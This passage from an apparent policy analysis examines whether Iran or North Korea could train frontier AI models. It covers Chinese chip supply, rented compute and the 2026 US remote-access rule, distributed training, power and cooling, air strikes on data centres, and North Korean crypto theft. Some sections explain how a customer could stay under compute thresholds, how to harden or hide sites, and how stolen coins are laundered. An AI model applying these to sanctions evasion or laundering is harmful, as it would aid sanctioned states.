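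An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the arithmetic dies through thousands of tiny wires. China still struggles with this. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and a teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Iran or North Korea would have to build this industry from almost nothing.

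### What China could spare

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. The table compares the three levels with Huawei's output, counting the Ascend 950DT, the version Huawei intends for training, as half an H100.

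| | H100-equivalents | Ascend 950DTs | Share of Huawei's 2026 computing output | Huawei's production time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 145,000 | 290,000 | 16% | 60 days |
| Level 2 | 5,800 | 11,600 | 0.7% | 2.4 days |
| Level 3 | 290 | 580 | 0.03% | 3 hours |

These shares understate how much a large gift would strain Huawei's supply, because half of its 2026 chips are a version with slower memory, designed for one stage of inference. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 950DTs, which have faster memory, this year. A Level 1 cluster would take nine-tenths of them. That is nearly twice the 160,000 that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Matching a late-2026 frontier run of 720,000 H100s would take the equivalent of about 80% of Huawei's 2026 chip output.

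Huawei also has more orders than it can fill. The 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Reuters sources said that in September Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT, 20–50% above its price two months earlier (China Economic Review, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*). At that price, the chips alone would cost about $430 million for a Level 2 cluster and about $11 billion for a Level 1 cluster. The second figure is close to the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

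The shortage has since grown. Some Chinese companies that switched to Ascend in the autumn, as Washington tightened its controls again, won't receive their 950DTs until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). The amount China can spare may not grow soon either. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce only around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

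The chip counts also assume that Ascends train as efficiently as H100s, at 40% of their peak speed. If Ascends reached only 25%, every count in the table would rise by 60%. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has improved since then. Huawei's chip-design arm says the software barrier has fallen over the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has published tools for using Ascends. But the DeepSeek code that 聯合新聞網 describes is for inference, and the large 950DT systems meant for training were still in testing late in 2026. A patron would probably have to send engineers along with the chips.

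### Why China might help, and why it hasn't openly

Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and The Straits Times names Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei is exploring. In September Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's 910C chip for a $494 million government project. Choosing it would be the first known case of a foreign government officially picking Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Any earlier deal with Tehran or Pyongyang was therefore not public. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company supplies a limited number of foreign customers but can't meet demand even in China and has no plans yet to expand abroad, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* relays from The Register.

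China could supply Iran more easily than North Korea, because the UN ban on computer sales covers only North Korea. A cluster would make Iran more dependent on Chinese parts and engineers, and would let China help a government hostile to the United States without sending it weapons. China also has a reason to supply North Korea, where it competes with Russia for influence, but a shipment would openly break the UN ban.

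China also has reasons to refuse. Chinese AI companies are waiting a year for the same chips. Beijing has a fragile trade truce with Washington, and US officials warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate American export rules. China would lose control of the hardware once it arrived. North Korea is a nuclear-armed neighbour that doesn't reliably take Chinese advice, and Beijing would have one less way to put pressure on it if it had its own cluster. China could get much of the diplomatic benefit by offering finished models or rented computing time instead, which it could withdraw.

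China could easily spare the chips for a Level 2 transfer, so the only obstacle is political. For a Level 1 transfer, it would also have to take most of the year's best training chips from its own companies, and it's hard to see what Iran or North Korea could offer to justify this.

Russia has fewer political reservations about supplying North Korea but far fewer chips to give. A former South Korean diplomat told NK News that Russia can't produce the high-performance chips that advanced AI needs. Like China, Russia is on the US list of countries that can't freely buy them. A search found no current figure for Russia's stock of accelerators. Russia could presumably spare the 37 servers of a Level 3 cluster, but for Level 2 it would have to give away chips it had smuggled in or bought from China.

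### Renting computing time abroad

*North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North in 2024, identified cloud computing as a gap in the sanctions. Services such as Microsoft Azure let customers use A100s and H100s over the internet, while sanctions and export controls mostly cover physical goods. 38 North urged governments to talk to cloud companies about screening new customers, but cited no case of North Korea renting such chips.

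At the time, US Commerce Department guidance said that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Many Chinese companies relied on this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there rented out capacity to China.

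The Commerce Department tried to close the gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, a set of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

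Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

At 40% of peak, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, more than two and a half times the proposed training cap. They would reach the cap in 38 days, and in 126 days they could do as much computation as DeepSeek used to train V3. A 100-day Level 3 run needs only 290 H100s, or 4.6 million TPP, so a data centre could rent out enough chips for one and stay well below the threshold. A 100-day Level 2 run would need nearly eight times the threshold.

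US embargoes bar American cloud companies from selling Iran or North Korea any computing time, even below the threshold, and a foreign company that sold it would risk sanctions itself. For these two countries, the rule mainly adds checks that might expose a disguised customer. It covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed abroad can come under it if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to ask data centres who directly or indirectly owns their customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also applies when a company elsewhere rents the chips to train a model for a customer in a listed country, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*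 (2026).

The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has the authority to regulate a foreign company's sale of computing time, since the department had earlier supported a bill granting that power, which Congress hasn't enacted. If a court ruled that the department lacks this authority, China would regain much more access than Iran or North Korea, because the embargoes on those two countries would still apply.

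Enforcement is slow compared with a training run. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting chips to China. Officials asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A customer could finish several Level 3 runs in that time. An order much smaller than Megaspeed's would also attract less attention.

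The United States has even less influence over a Chinese data centre of Ascend chips, because a Chinese provider that had decided to serve Iran wouldn't apply for an American licence. Renting would also suit the Chinese government better than giving Iran the chips, since 11,600 cards rented out for a 100-day Level 2 run would go back to Chinese customers afterwards.

### Training over many small sites

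A government that couldn't get one large cluster might try spreading training over many small ones, at home or in several countries. The main problem is slow links between the sites. Each chip in one of Nvidia's current racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Links between cities are usually far slower, and all the chips at a site share them.

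Exchanging the 140 gigabytes of corrections for a 70-billion-weight model over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take about 19 minutes at each step. A Level 3 run on a model of this size covers about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 300,000 steps of 8 million tokens each, so exchanging corrections after every step would take more than ten years. Published methods exchange them far less often, which can reduce the delay to days, though the model may learn less from the same computation. In the simplest of these methods, each site also needs enough memory for the whole model. A 70-billion-weight model requires at least two eight-chip servers per site, so the 37 servers of a Level 3 cluster could form at most 18 sites.

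Spreading a Level 3 run across sites is therefore possible, but it makes the run slower and harder to manage. A Level 2 run would need hundreds of sites of that size, each of which would need power and repairs and could be discovered. Splitting a rented run between data centres would not avoid the American threshold either, because the rule applies to the combined capacity of linked sites.

Iran's outside connections are unreliable for most people but perhaps not for the state. The government shut off the global internet when the war began on 28 February 2026, and the blackout was still in force in late May, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* (2026). People with government connections kept access through a privileged service. An official on Iran's cyberspace council said then that Tehran had imported Chinese equipment to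 make the restrictions permanent while exempting selected users. Those users would probably include a state laboratory, and sites inside Iran could exchange data over domestic lines. The more serious risk is that war damage or a shutdown cuts those lines during a training run.

A search found no current measurement of North Korea's internet capacity. In the late 2010s, its known connections ran through one state-owned company in China and one in Russia. If that is still true, either neighbour could see how much data was crossing its border and could slow or block the traffic. A training run split between sites in North Korea and abroad would then be very hard to sustain without Chinese and Russian consent.

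A renter who uses a single foreign cluster needs far less network capacity. The chips exchange corrections to the weights inside the data centre, so the customer only sends instructions and downloads the finished model. A 70-billion-weight model is a file of about 140 gigabytes, which takes around three hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

### Who can stop the run

If Iran or North Korea rented a cluster abroad, it would be commissioning a training run rather than hosting one, and the government of the country where the chips are located could order the operator to switch them off. Training on donated chips in either country would count as hosting, although the donor could still withhold spare parts and engineers.

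A host country has limited control over a rented training run, because the customer can download copies of the weights that the training software saves along the way. If the host government cuts off a 100-day run on day 60, the customer may already have a usable model with 60% of its planned training, and could continue the run on other chips. Once the customer has the final weights, switching off the cluster doesn't take the model away. The host government would therefore have to notice the run and act within weeks, and at Level 3 it would be looking for 290 chips in a data centre that may hold many thousands.

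## Electricity and a safe site

A state that trains AI on its own soil has to power the chips day and night and protect them from attack. People usually cite Iran's bitcoin mining as evidence that it could supply the power. By official estimates, unlicensed mines alone use more than 1,400 megawatts, seven times what a Level 1 cluster needs.

### How Iran turns electricity into imports

About every ten minutes, the bitcoin network pays new coins to whoever first solves a guessing puzzle. Mining machines guess by running numbers through a formula called a hash function, and a miner's income depends on how many hashes per second its machines can make. Electricity is the main running cost. Iran has gas and oil that sanctions make hard to sell, and mining gives it another way to earn money from them, without needing a foreign bank to approve the payment. As ChainCatcher describes it, power stations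 burn the surplus fuel, miners use the electricity to earn coins, and the coins buy hard currency or goods abroad.

Iran legalised industrial mining in 2019. According to cryptonewsbb's *Iran crisis puts the regime's $7.8 billion crypto shadow economy in spotlight* (2026), licensed operators get subsidised power and must sell their coins to the central bank, and Iran has used bitcoin to pay for imports. The subsidy is limited because the cabinet tied licensed miners' tariffs to the price of exported electricity, well above what households and factories pay. TodayOnChain gives a price range of 1 to 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and attributes illegal mining to high tariffs.

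Bitcoin mining is profitable with electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour but loses money at 5 cents. A common machine, the Antminer S19, computes about 100 trillion hashes a second and draws about 3.25 kilowatts. In mid-2026 the world's miners together computed about 1,000 exahashes (10²¹ hashes) a second, and bitcoin had fallen more than 45% from its peak of $126,000, according to CryptoRank's *Iran's Crypto Mining Sector Hit Hard As Hashrate Drops Nearly 80%*. At $69,000 a coin, the machine's share of the 450 bitcoins created each day is worth about $3.10, or 4 cents for every kilowatt-hour it uses. A miner paying 1 cent for electricity keeps three-quarters of that.

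CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran's power grid* (2026) repeats a claim that the electricity to mine one bitcoin costs $1,324 in Iran. That is far too low for an S19 mining machine, which would need about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours. Even at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity would cost $17,000. A miner could pay as little as $1,324 only by stealing most of the power.

Many Iranian cryptocurrency miners steal electricity. In 2021 Iran had 50 licensed mining centres, which together used 209 megawatts, and about 85% of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021). The government banned all mining that summer to save power. It also sent spies to look for machines, which people had hidden in mosques and other places. By 2025 more than 95% of some 427,000 machines were unlicensed, according to the head of Tehran province's power distributor, cited in MEXC's *Iran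 Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*. He said some miners pose as factories to get cheap industrial power, while others hide their machines in tunnels.

The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that also runs much of Iran's economy, are among the miners. ChainCatcher cites reports that by 2019–2020 the Guards and bodies under the then supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, were mining on a large scale, and TodayOnChain also mentions farms linked to the Guards. Neither source gives the Guards' share of mining. Other miners face a crackdown. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the deputy energy minister was again offering rewards for tips. *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (ПРАЙМ, 2026) reports that in December, with gas short and power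 cuts planned for the winter, parliament made unlicensed mining an offence punishable by confiscation.

### How much mining is left

Estimates of Iran's share of the world's Bitcoin mining have varied widely. The University of Cambridge put it at 3.4% in early 2020. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated about 4.5% in 2021, a share worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Yellow's *Iran's Bitcoin Mining Share Is Shrinking* (2026) gives a peak of 7.5% for 2021 and estimates for early 2026 ranging from 5% to below 1%.

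During the war, Iran's Bitcoin mining fell by about 7 exahashes a second in one quarter, leaving about 2, according to data from Hashrate Index, a service owned by the mining company Luxor, reported in Index.vn's *Iran's Bitcoin hashrate falls 77% over the past quarter amid conflict* (2026). The remaining capacity is 0.2% of the world total.

This is hard to reconcile with the official figures. If 427,000 machines draw 1,400 megawatts, each uses about 3.3 kilowatts, the same as an S19. That many S19s would produce 43 exahashes a second, or about 4% of the world total. WIRED's estimate in *Iran's crypto sector was a lifeline through sanctions* (Al Jouaid) is higher still, at 700,000 machines and 2,000 megawatts. But producing 2 exahashes a second would take only 65 megawatts with S19s, or about 200 with machines from 2016.

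Some of the gap may reflect a real decline, since the war damaged the grid and cut most users off from the global internet. Luxor may also be missing miners who hide their location by routing traffic through other countries. Officials also have a motive to overstate illegal mining, because they can blame miners for blackouts.

Iran's mining income is just as uncertain. At $69,000 a coin, Iran would take in about $23 million a year at a 0.2% share, or about $490 million at 4.3%, before paying for electricity and machines. Most of it would go to unlicensed miners rather than the central bank. The often-quoted figure of $7.78 billion, from the analytics firm Chainalysis, covers Iran's whole cryptocurrency economy in 2025, so it is a poor measure of mining income.

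### Why a mine is not a data centre

Bitcoin mining machines can't train a model. Their chips only compute one hash function, SHA-256. They can't do the general multiplication and addition that training requires, and they have almost no memory to hold a model's weights. Anyone converting a mine for AI training would have to replace every machine.

Power cuts also disrupt a training cluster more than a cryptocurrency mine. A miner loses only the income from the hours without power, so governments and grid operators can order mines to switch off at peak times. A sudden cut to a training cluster erases all progress since the last saved copy and can damage equipment. Planned cuts are less serious. A run that stopped for two hours every day, with time to save and restart, would take perhaps 10% longer.

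Cooling and networking are harder to improvise. A typical cryptocurrency mine blows outside air through machines that draw about 3 kilowatts each. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and one of Nvidia's current racks draws around 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The new owner would also have to install fast links between chips, which a mine lacks.

An AI data centre can reuse a cryptocurrency mine's grid connection and transformers, and sometimes its building. These are very valuable in the United States, where a new connection can take years. Galaxy, an American cryptocurrency company, bought the Helios mine in West Texas in December 2022 for $65 million, with about 180 megawatts of capacity. In 2025 it borrowed $1.4 billion and added $350 million of its own to turn part of the site into a data centre with 133 megawatts for computing hardware. That money was for the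 building, cooling and electrical equipment, because the tenant, CoreWeave, supplies the chips. Galaxy bought the mine cheaply during a slump, but even at several times the price, the mine would have been a small part of the total cost.

Galaxy's conversion works out at about $13 million per megawatt. At that rate, a Level 2 site would cost around $100 million excluding chips, nearly as much as Iran's known AI budget. Labour is cheaper in Iran, but imported cooling equipment and switchgear cost more under sanctions.

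Iran's mines are also much smaller than Helios. The 50 licensed centres of 2021 averaged about 4 megawatts, which is ten times what a Level 3 cluster needs but half of what a Level 2 cluster needs. The illegal mines are far smaller. The 104 that inspectors found in Tehran province used 3,359 kilowatts in total, or about 32 kilowatts each. Even if all 1,400 megawatts exist, they are spread over thousands of small connections, and Iran couldn't deliver that power to one site without building new power lines.

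### What the two grids could supply

Iran has about 100,000 megawatts of power stations but can't run them all at once, partly because of heat, drought and fuel shortages. In June 2026 parliament's research centre projected a summer peak supply of 68,420 megawatts and a shortfall of 13,640 megawatts, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026). The article puts the shortfall at roughly a third of the average load in 2024, which implies an average load of about 41,000 megawatts, or 360 terawatt-hours a year.

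North Korea publishes no electricity statistics. The South Korean government estimates that in the early 2020s the North had a little over 8,000 megawatts of capacity and generated about 25 terawatt-hours a year, so its plants ran at roughly a third of capacity on average. More than half the output comes from hydroelectric dams, which produce less in the dry months.

| | Power | Electricity in a year | Share of Iran's projected peak supply, summer 2026 | Share of North Korea's annual output |
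|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (computing hardware only) | 946 MW | 8.3 TWh | 1.4% | 33% |
| Level 1 | 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 0.3% | 7% |
| Level 2 | 8 MW | 0.07 TWh | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Level 3 | 0.4 MW | 0.0035 TWh | under 0.001% | 0.01% |

Iran has no spare electricity in summer. In 2025 the authorities repeatedly closed offices and banks to save power. In 2026 the president and the energy minister both promised a summer without cuts, but Al Jazeera's *تحت وطأة الحر والقصف* reported from Tehran in July that the cuts had returned with the first severe heatwave. Residents were used to outages of about two hours. One outage cut power to the servers at Sharif University of Technology during an online exam, and the university had to postpone 38 exams.

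The war made the shortage worse. A deputy energy minister said that the 40 days of fighting to 8 April had heavily damaged power stations with more than 7,000 megawatts of capacity, and that engineers had restored more than 2,500 megawatts (Ahıshalı, 2026). In August, the energy minister put the lost capacity at 4,200 megawatts (APA, 2026). In July, Al Jazeera had reported the same figure from a senior grid official, along with damage at more than 2,000 points on the network.

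But Iran could power a data centre without spare electricity by taking it from other users. The state could cut supply to either of the country's two largest electricity users, the steelmakers Mobarakeh and Khuzestan. It could also schedule a 100-day run for autumn, after the air-conditioning season and before the winter gas shortage. At Level 1, the extra demand would increase the projected summer shortfall by only 1.5%. It would be harder to deliver 200 megawatts reliably to one place, with substations and backup equipment, while the grid was still under repair.

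Iran could power a copy of Colossus 2 only by making its blackouts noticeably worse. In North Korea, a copy would use a third of the country's electricity. North Korea could in theory power a Level 1 cluster, since the Huichon hydroelectric plant alone has a nominal capacity of 300 megawatts. Diverting two-thirds of that, or 200 megawatts, would take power from factories that have priority over households, and many households already get only a few hours of electricity a day. Output would also fall in the dry season, so one dam probably could not supply 200 megawatts steadily.

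Either country could easily power Levels 2 and 3, even without the grid. A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 100 days at Level 3 would take around 260,000 litres, enough to fill about nine tanker lorries. Level 2 would take 5.2 million litres over the same period. That is about 6.5% of the 500,000 barrels of refined fuel that North Korea may import each year under UN rules, and it smuggles in more than that.

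### Bombs on data centres

Early on 6 April 2026, US-Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's best-known AI site, the data centre at Sharif University that ran the national AI platform. The site had lasted a little over a year. Iran's first vice-president said the aircraft used bunker-buster bombs, according to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*. The attack killed nobody on campus, because the university was teaching online.

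Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the centre had been training Persian-language models for two years and served hundreds of companies, according to Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026). He believes the attackers wanted to stop Iran from mastering AI. The United States and Israel say they struck targets connected to Iran's war effort, but neither has publicly explained the strike on the centre.

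The reports on the strike also describe Iran's hardware in unusual detail. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران* describes a 400-gigabit network, the speed common in H100 clusters, and an expected capacity of 400 petaflops (400 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) by 2026. If the capacity figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 400 H100s, enough to finish a Level 3 run in 72 days at 40% of peak. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 200 H100s, which would take roughly 145 days.

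This was a goal, though, and nobody outside Iran has confirmed how much of it was in place at the time of the bombing. Tajrishi later put the university's total losses at about $53 million, including buildings and other equipment. At three times the normal price, 400 H100s would account for $36 million of that. The centre may well have had fewer or older chips than planned, or some may have survived.

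Satellite images still showed obvious damage on 12 June. Tajrishi promised to rebuild on the campus, but he gave no date or budget and didn't say where new chips would come from. Rebuilding there would put the replacement on a site that the attackers have already hit.

Iran had used the same tactic a month earlier, in March, when its drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, knocking out banking, payment and delivery services. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the site's role in supporting the enemy's military. In the same month, a US-Israeli missile hit a Sepah Bank digital security centre in Tehran, according to Asia Society.

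The damage in the Gulf was lasting. Johnson reports in *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point* that Amazon told customers in September that it couldn't restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. Johnson is a partisan blogger. PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) carries the same news, but PressTV is Iranian state media and has its own reasons to publicise it. Amazon splits each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, a protection that a training cluster on a single site doesn't have.

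Iran has threatened to go further. In April the Revolutionary Guards released a video showing Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, and promised "complete and utter annihilation" of such sites if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) notes that the site's first 200 megawatts of capacity could support about 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is about as much power as a Level 1 cluster draws. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could hit American companies' data centres in the region if the war resumed. He named no sites, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

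How much these strikes achieved is debatable. By Johnson's count, they hit only three of about 233 data centres in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the strikes failed because the Gulf states are continuing with their AI plans. But those states can spread their losses over many sites and buy replacements openly. Iran had one well-known AI centre and can replace its chips only through smugglers or a patron. Johnson also cites reports that Abu Dhabi is splitting the Stargate campus into smaller sites around the country. If that is true, even a rich state with American air defences considers one large campus too exposed.

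### Whether Iran could protect a new site

By early December 2026 Iran and the United States had only a nominal ceasefire. President Trump had announced it on 8 April, and a further agreement in June soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf. Talks had been stuck for months, the US navy was blockading Iranian ports, and tankers were hitting mines in the strait (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). American jets struck a missile launch site on Qeshm Island on 17 November (Carlin, *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War*, 2026).

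A return to full war was possible but not clearly imminent. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said he saw no reason for military action while Iran's economy was getting worse. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, wanted a joint strike and complained that talks on forming a new Israeli government were delaying it, according to Al Bayan's *الأمريكيون راضون عن نتائج الحصار وإسرائيل تتلهف لضرب إيران*.

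A cluster in Iran would be within reach of two air forces that have already bombed one. The blockade also makes it harder to import heavy equipment such as transformers and chillers by sea. A Level 1 project would take many months to build and another 100 days to run, and the ceasefire would have to hold throughout. However, Iran could hide a Level 3 cluster in an ordinary basement, and an enemy would have to learn of it before bombing it.

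Iran could also build underground, as it did for its missiles and uranium enrichment, but that didn't keep the United States from dropping 14 of its largest bunker-buster bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Israeli attack on Natanz that month is a closer parallel for a computing site. It destroyed the substation and backup generators above ground, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges in the halls below. Accelerators would probably survive a power cut better than centrifuges, but the training run would stop until someone replaced the electrical equipment.

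### North Korea's bunkers

North Korea is much safer from air attack than Iran. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it has about 50 nuclear warheads, and its artillery can reach Seoul. An American president who bombed a North Korean data centre would risk nuclear war, and it's hard to imagine one taking that risk over a Level 2 training run. Deterrence offers less protection against sabotage or a cyberattack, which the attacker can deny.

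North Korea also has long experience of building underground. American bombing destroyed most of its cities during the Korean War, and it has since dug shelters, arms factories, aircraft hangars and a nuclear test site into its mountains. Its engineers should therefore be able to excavate space for a few hundred racks of servers.

Cooling is the bigger problem, because practically all the electricity that goes into a cluster comes out as heat. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the tunnel walls would absorb little of it after the first days and pumps or fans would have to carry the rest to the surface. The water needed follows from a simple formula:

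Litres per second = heat in kilowatts ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

If the cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through, Level 3 needs about 10 litres a second, which a modest pump and pipe can deliver. Level 2 needs about 190 litres a second, and Level 1 about 4,800, or nearly 5 cubic metres. For the same 10°C rise, air cooling would require moving some 660 cubic metres a second through the tunnels at Level 2 and more than 16,000 at Level 1.

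A tunnel beside one of North Korea's hydroelectric dams would have cold river water and electricity close by. The country looks well able to build such a site for Level 2. A Level 1 site would need large intake pipes, pumps and power lines on the surface, and warm water would pour into the river throughout the training run. Burial would protect the chips from bombs, but it would do little to conceal a site of that size.

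Backup power is also harder to provide underground. Diesel generators need air and a way to vent exhaust, so they usually sit near an entrance or on the surface. Batteries can run underground, but covering a two-hour outage at Level 2 would take 16 megawatt-hours of storage, roughly the capacity of 250 electric cars. North Korea could import that many batteries from China only by breaking the same UN ban on electrical equipment that covers the chips.

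## Whether stolen cryptocurrency could pay for it

North Korea has probably stolen more cryptocurrency in 2026 than in all earlier years combined. Most of it came from a single theft on 29 October, when hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The stolen sum exceeds the price of the chips for a Level 1 cluster, which would be about $4.4 billion at $30,000 each, but North Korea can spend only part of the money and would still have to find someone willing to sell it the chips.

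### The thefts so far

Every transfer of a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin appears on a public ledger (a blockchain), so analysts can often follow stolen coins even when they can't see who holds them. Chainalysis, a company that does this work, publishes yearly totals for thefts it links to North Korea. The Record reports Chainalysis's figures for 2023 and 2024, and Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025) gives the total for 2025.

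Governments make their own estimates of the thefts. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) gives a lower figure for 2024 than Chainalysis because it includes only thefts that the team's eleven member states could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. For 2025, Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) quotes a US total close to Chainalysis's. The 2026 figure comes from TRM Labs, another tracing company, as reported in Financial Express' *'Political provocation'*.

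| | Chainalysis | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $660.5 million | |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | at least $1.19 billion (monitoring team) |
| 2025 | at least $2.02 billion | more than $2 billion (US State Department) |
| 2026, to early November | | $7.4 billion (TRM Labs) |

Chainalysis put North Korea's all-time total at $6.75 billion at the end of 2025, less than TRM Labs counts for 2026 alone. North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency theft has also grown. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) puts it at about 59% of the $3.4 billion stolen worldwide in 2025, and Chainalysis puts it at almost 90% for 2026.

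One large theft accounts for most of the money in each of the last two years. The monitoring team lists nine thefts between January and September 2025, totaling $1.65 billion, of which $1.46 billion came from the exchange Bybit. The other eight brought in $186 million, about the price of the chips for Level 2. In 2026, the Binance theft makes up about 86% of TRM's total. North Korea can save the money from a large theft and spend it on a cluster later, but it can't count on another one in time to pay for the next building phase.

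### Who attributes them to North Korea

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft of 21 February 2025 to North Korea five days after it happened. The FBI calls the hackers TraderTraitor. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team later described how the theft worked, using material from its member governments and private security companies.

Bybit kept most of its coins in an offline wallet and used software from another company, Safe{Wallet}, to approve transfers. The hackers probably posed as recruiters and sent one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers a job test containing malicious code. From the developer's computer, they reached Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account and changed what Bybit's staff saw on screen. Staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer gave the hackers control of the wallet. One member government had information that a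 TraderTraitor hacker had examined the targeted wallet address before the theft.

On 31 October 2026, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI blamed the same group in a statement quoted by Financial Express (2026). TRM Labs had already suspected hackers linked to North Korea. According to a Justice Department court filing described in Protos' *DoJ says Lazarus hijacked 32 Binance platform addresses*, hackers posing as recruiters persuaded a Binance employee to run malware. They then took control of Binance's online wallets through a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an ordinary wallet run program code.

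North Korea denies involvement in the theft. Kim Yo Jong, leader Kim Jong Un's sister, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and accused Washington of blaming her country for any large cybercrime, according to Boston 25 News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*. When asked about the theft at a Halloween party, President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea," but added that investigators might still establish that it was.

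The case for North Korean responsibility is strong. The FBI, the Justice Department and several tracing companies agree, and the Justice Department has relied on the attribution in court. The fake job offer is weaker evidence, since anyone could copy a method that security companies have publicly described for years. Some of the Bybit evidence comes from intelligence that governments haven't released, so outsiders can't check all of it.

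### From stolen coins to spendable money

A successful theft can still yield almost no usable money. In March 2024, probable North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, but the services they used to move the coins to other blockchains limited the size of each transfer. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the workers cashed out $6,220 and returned the stolen coins the next day.

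TraderTraitor is much better prepared. The team describes a common sequence in which the hackers first swap stolen tokens for major coins such as ether and bitcoin. They may then pass these through mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where each came from, and bridges, which move value between blockchains. Finally, they buy Tether, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar, and send it to brokers, usually in China. The brokers keep a cut and pay out ordinary money, often through bank cards issued in China.

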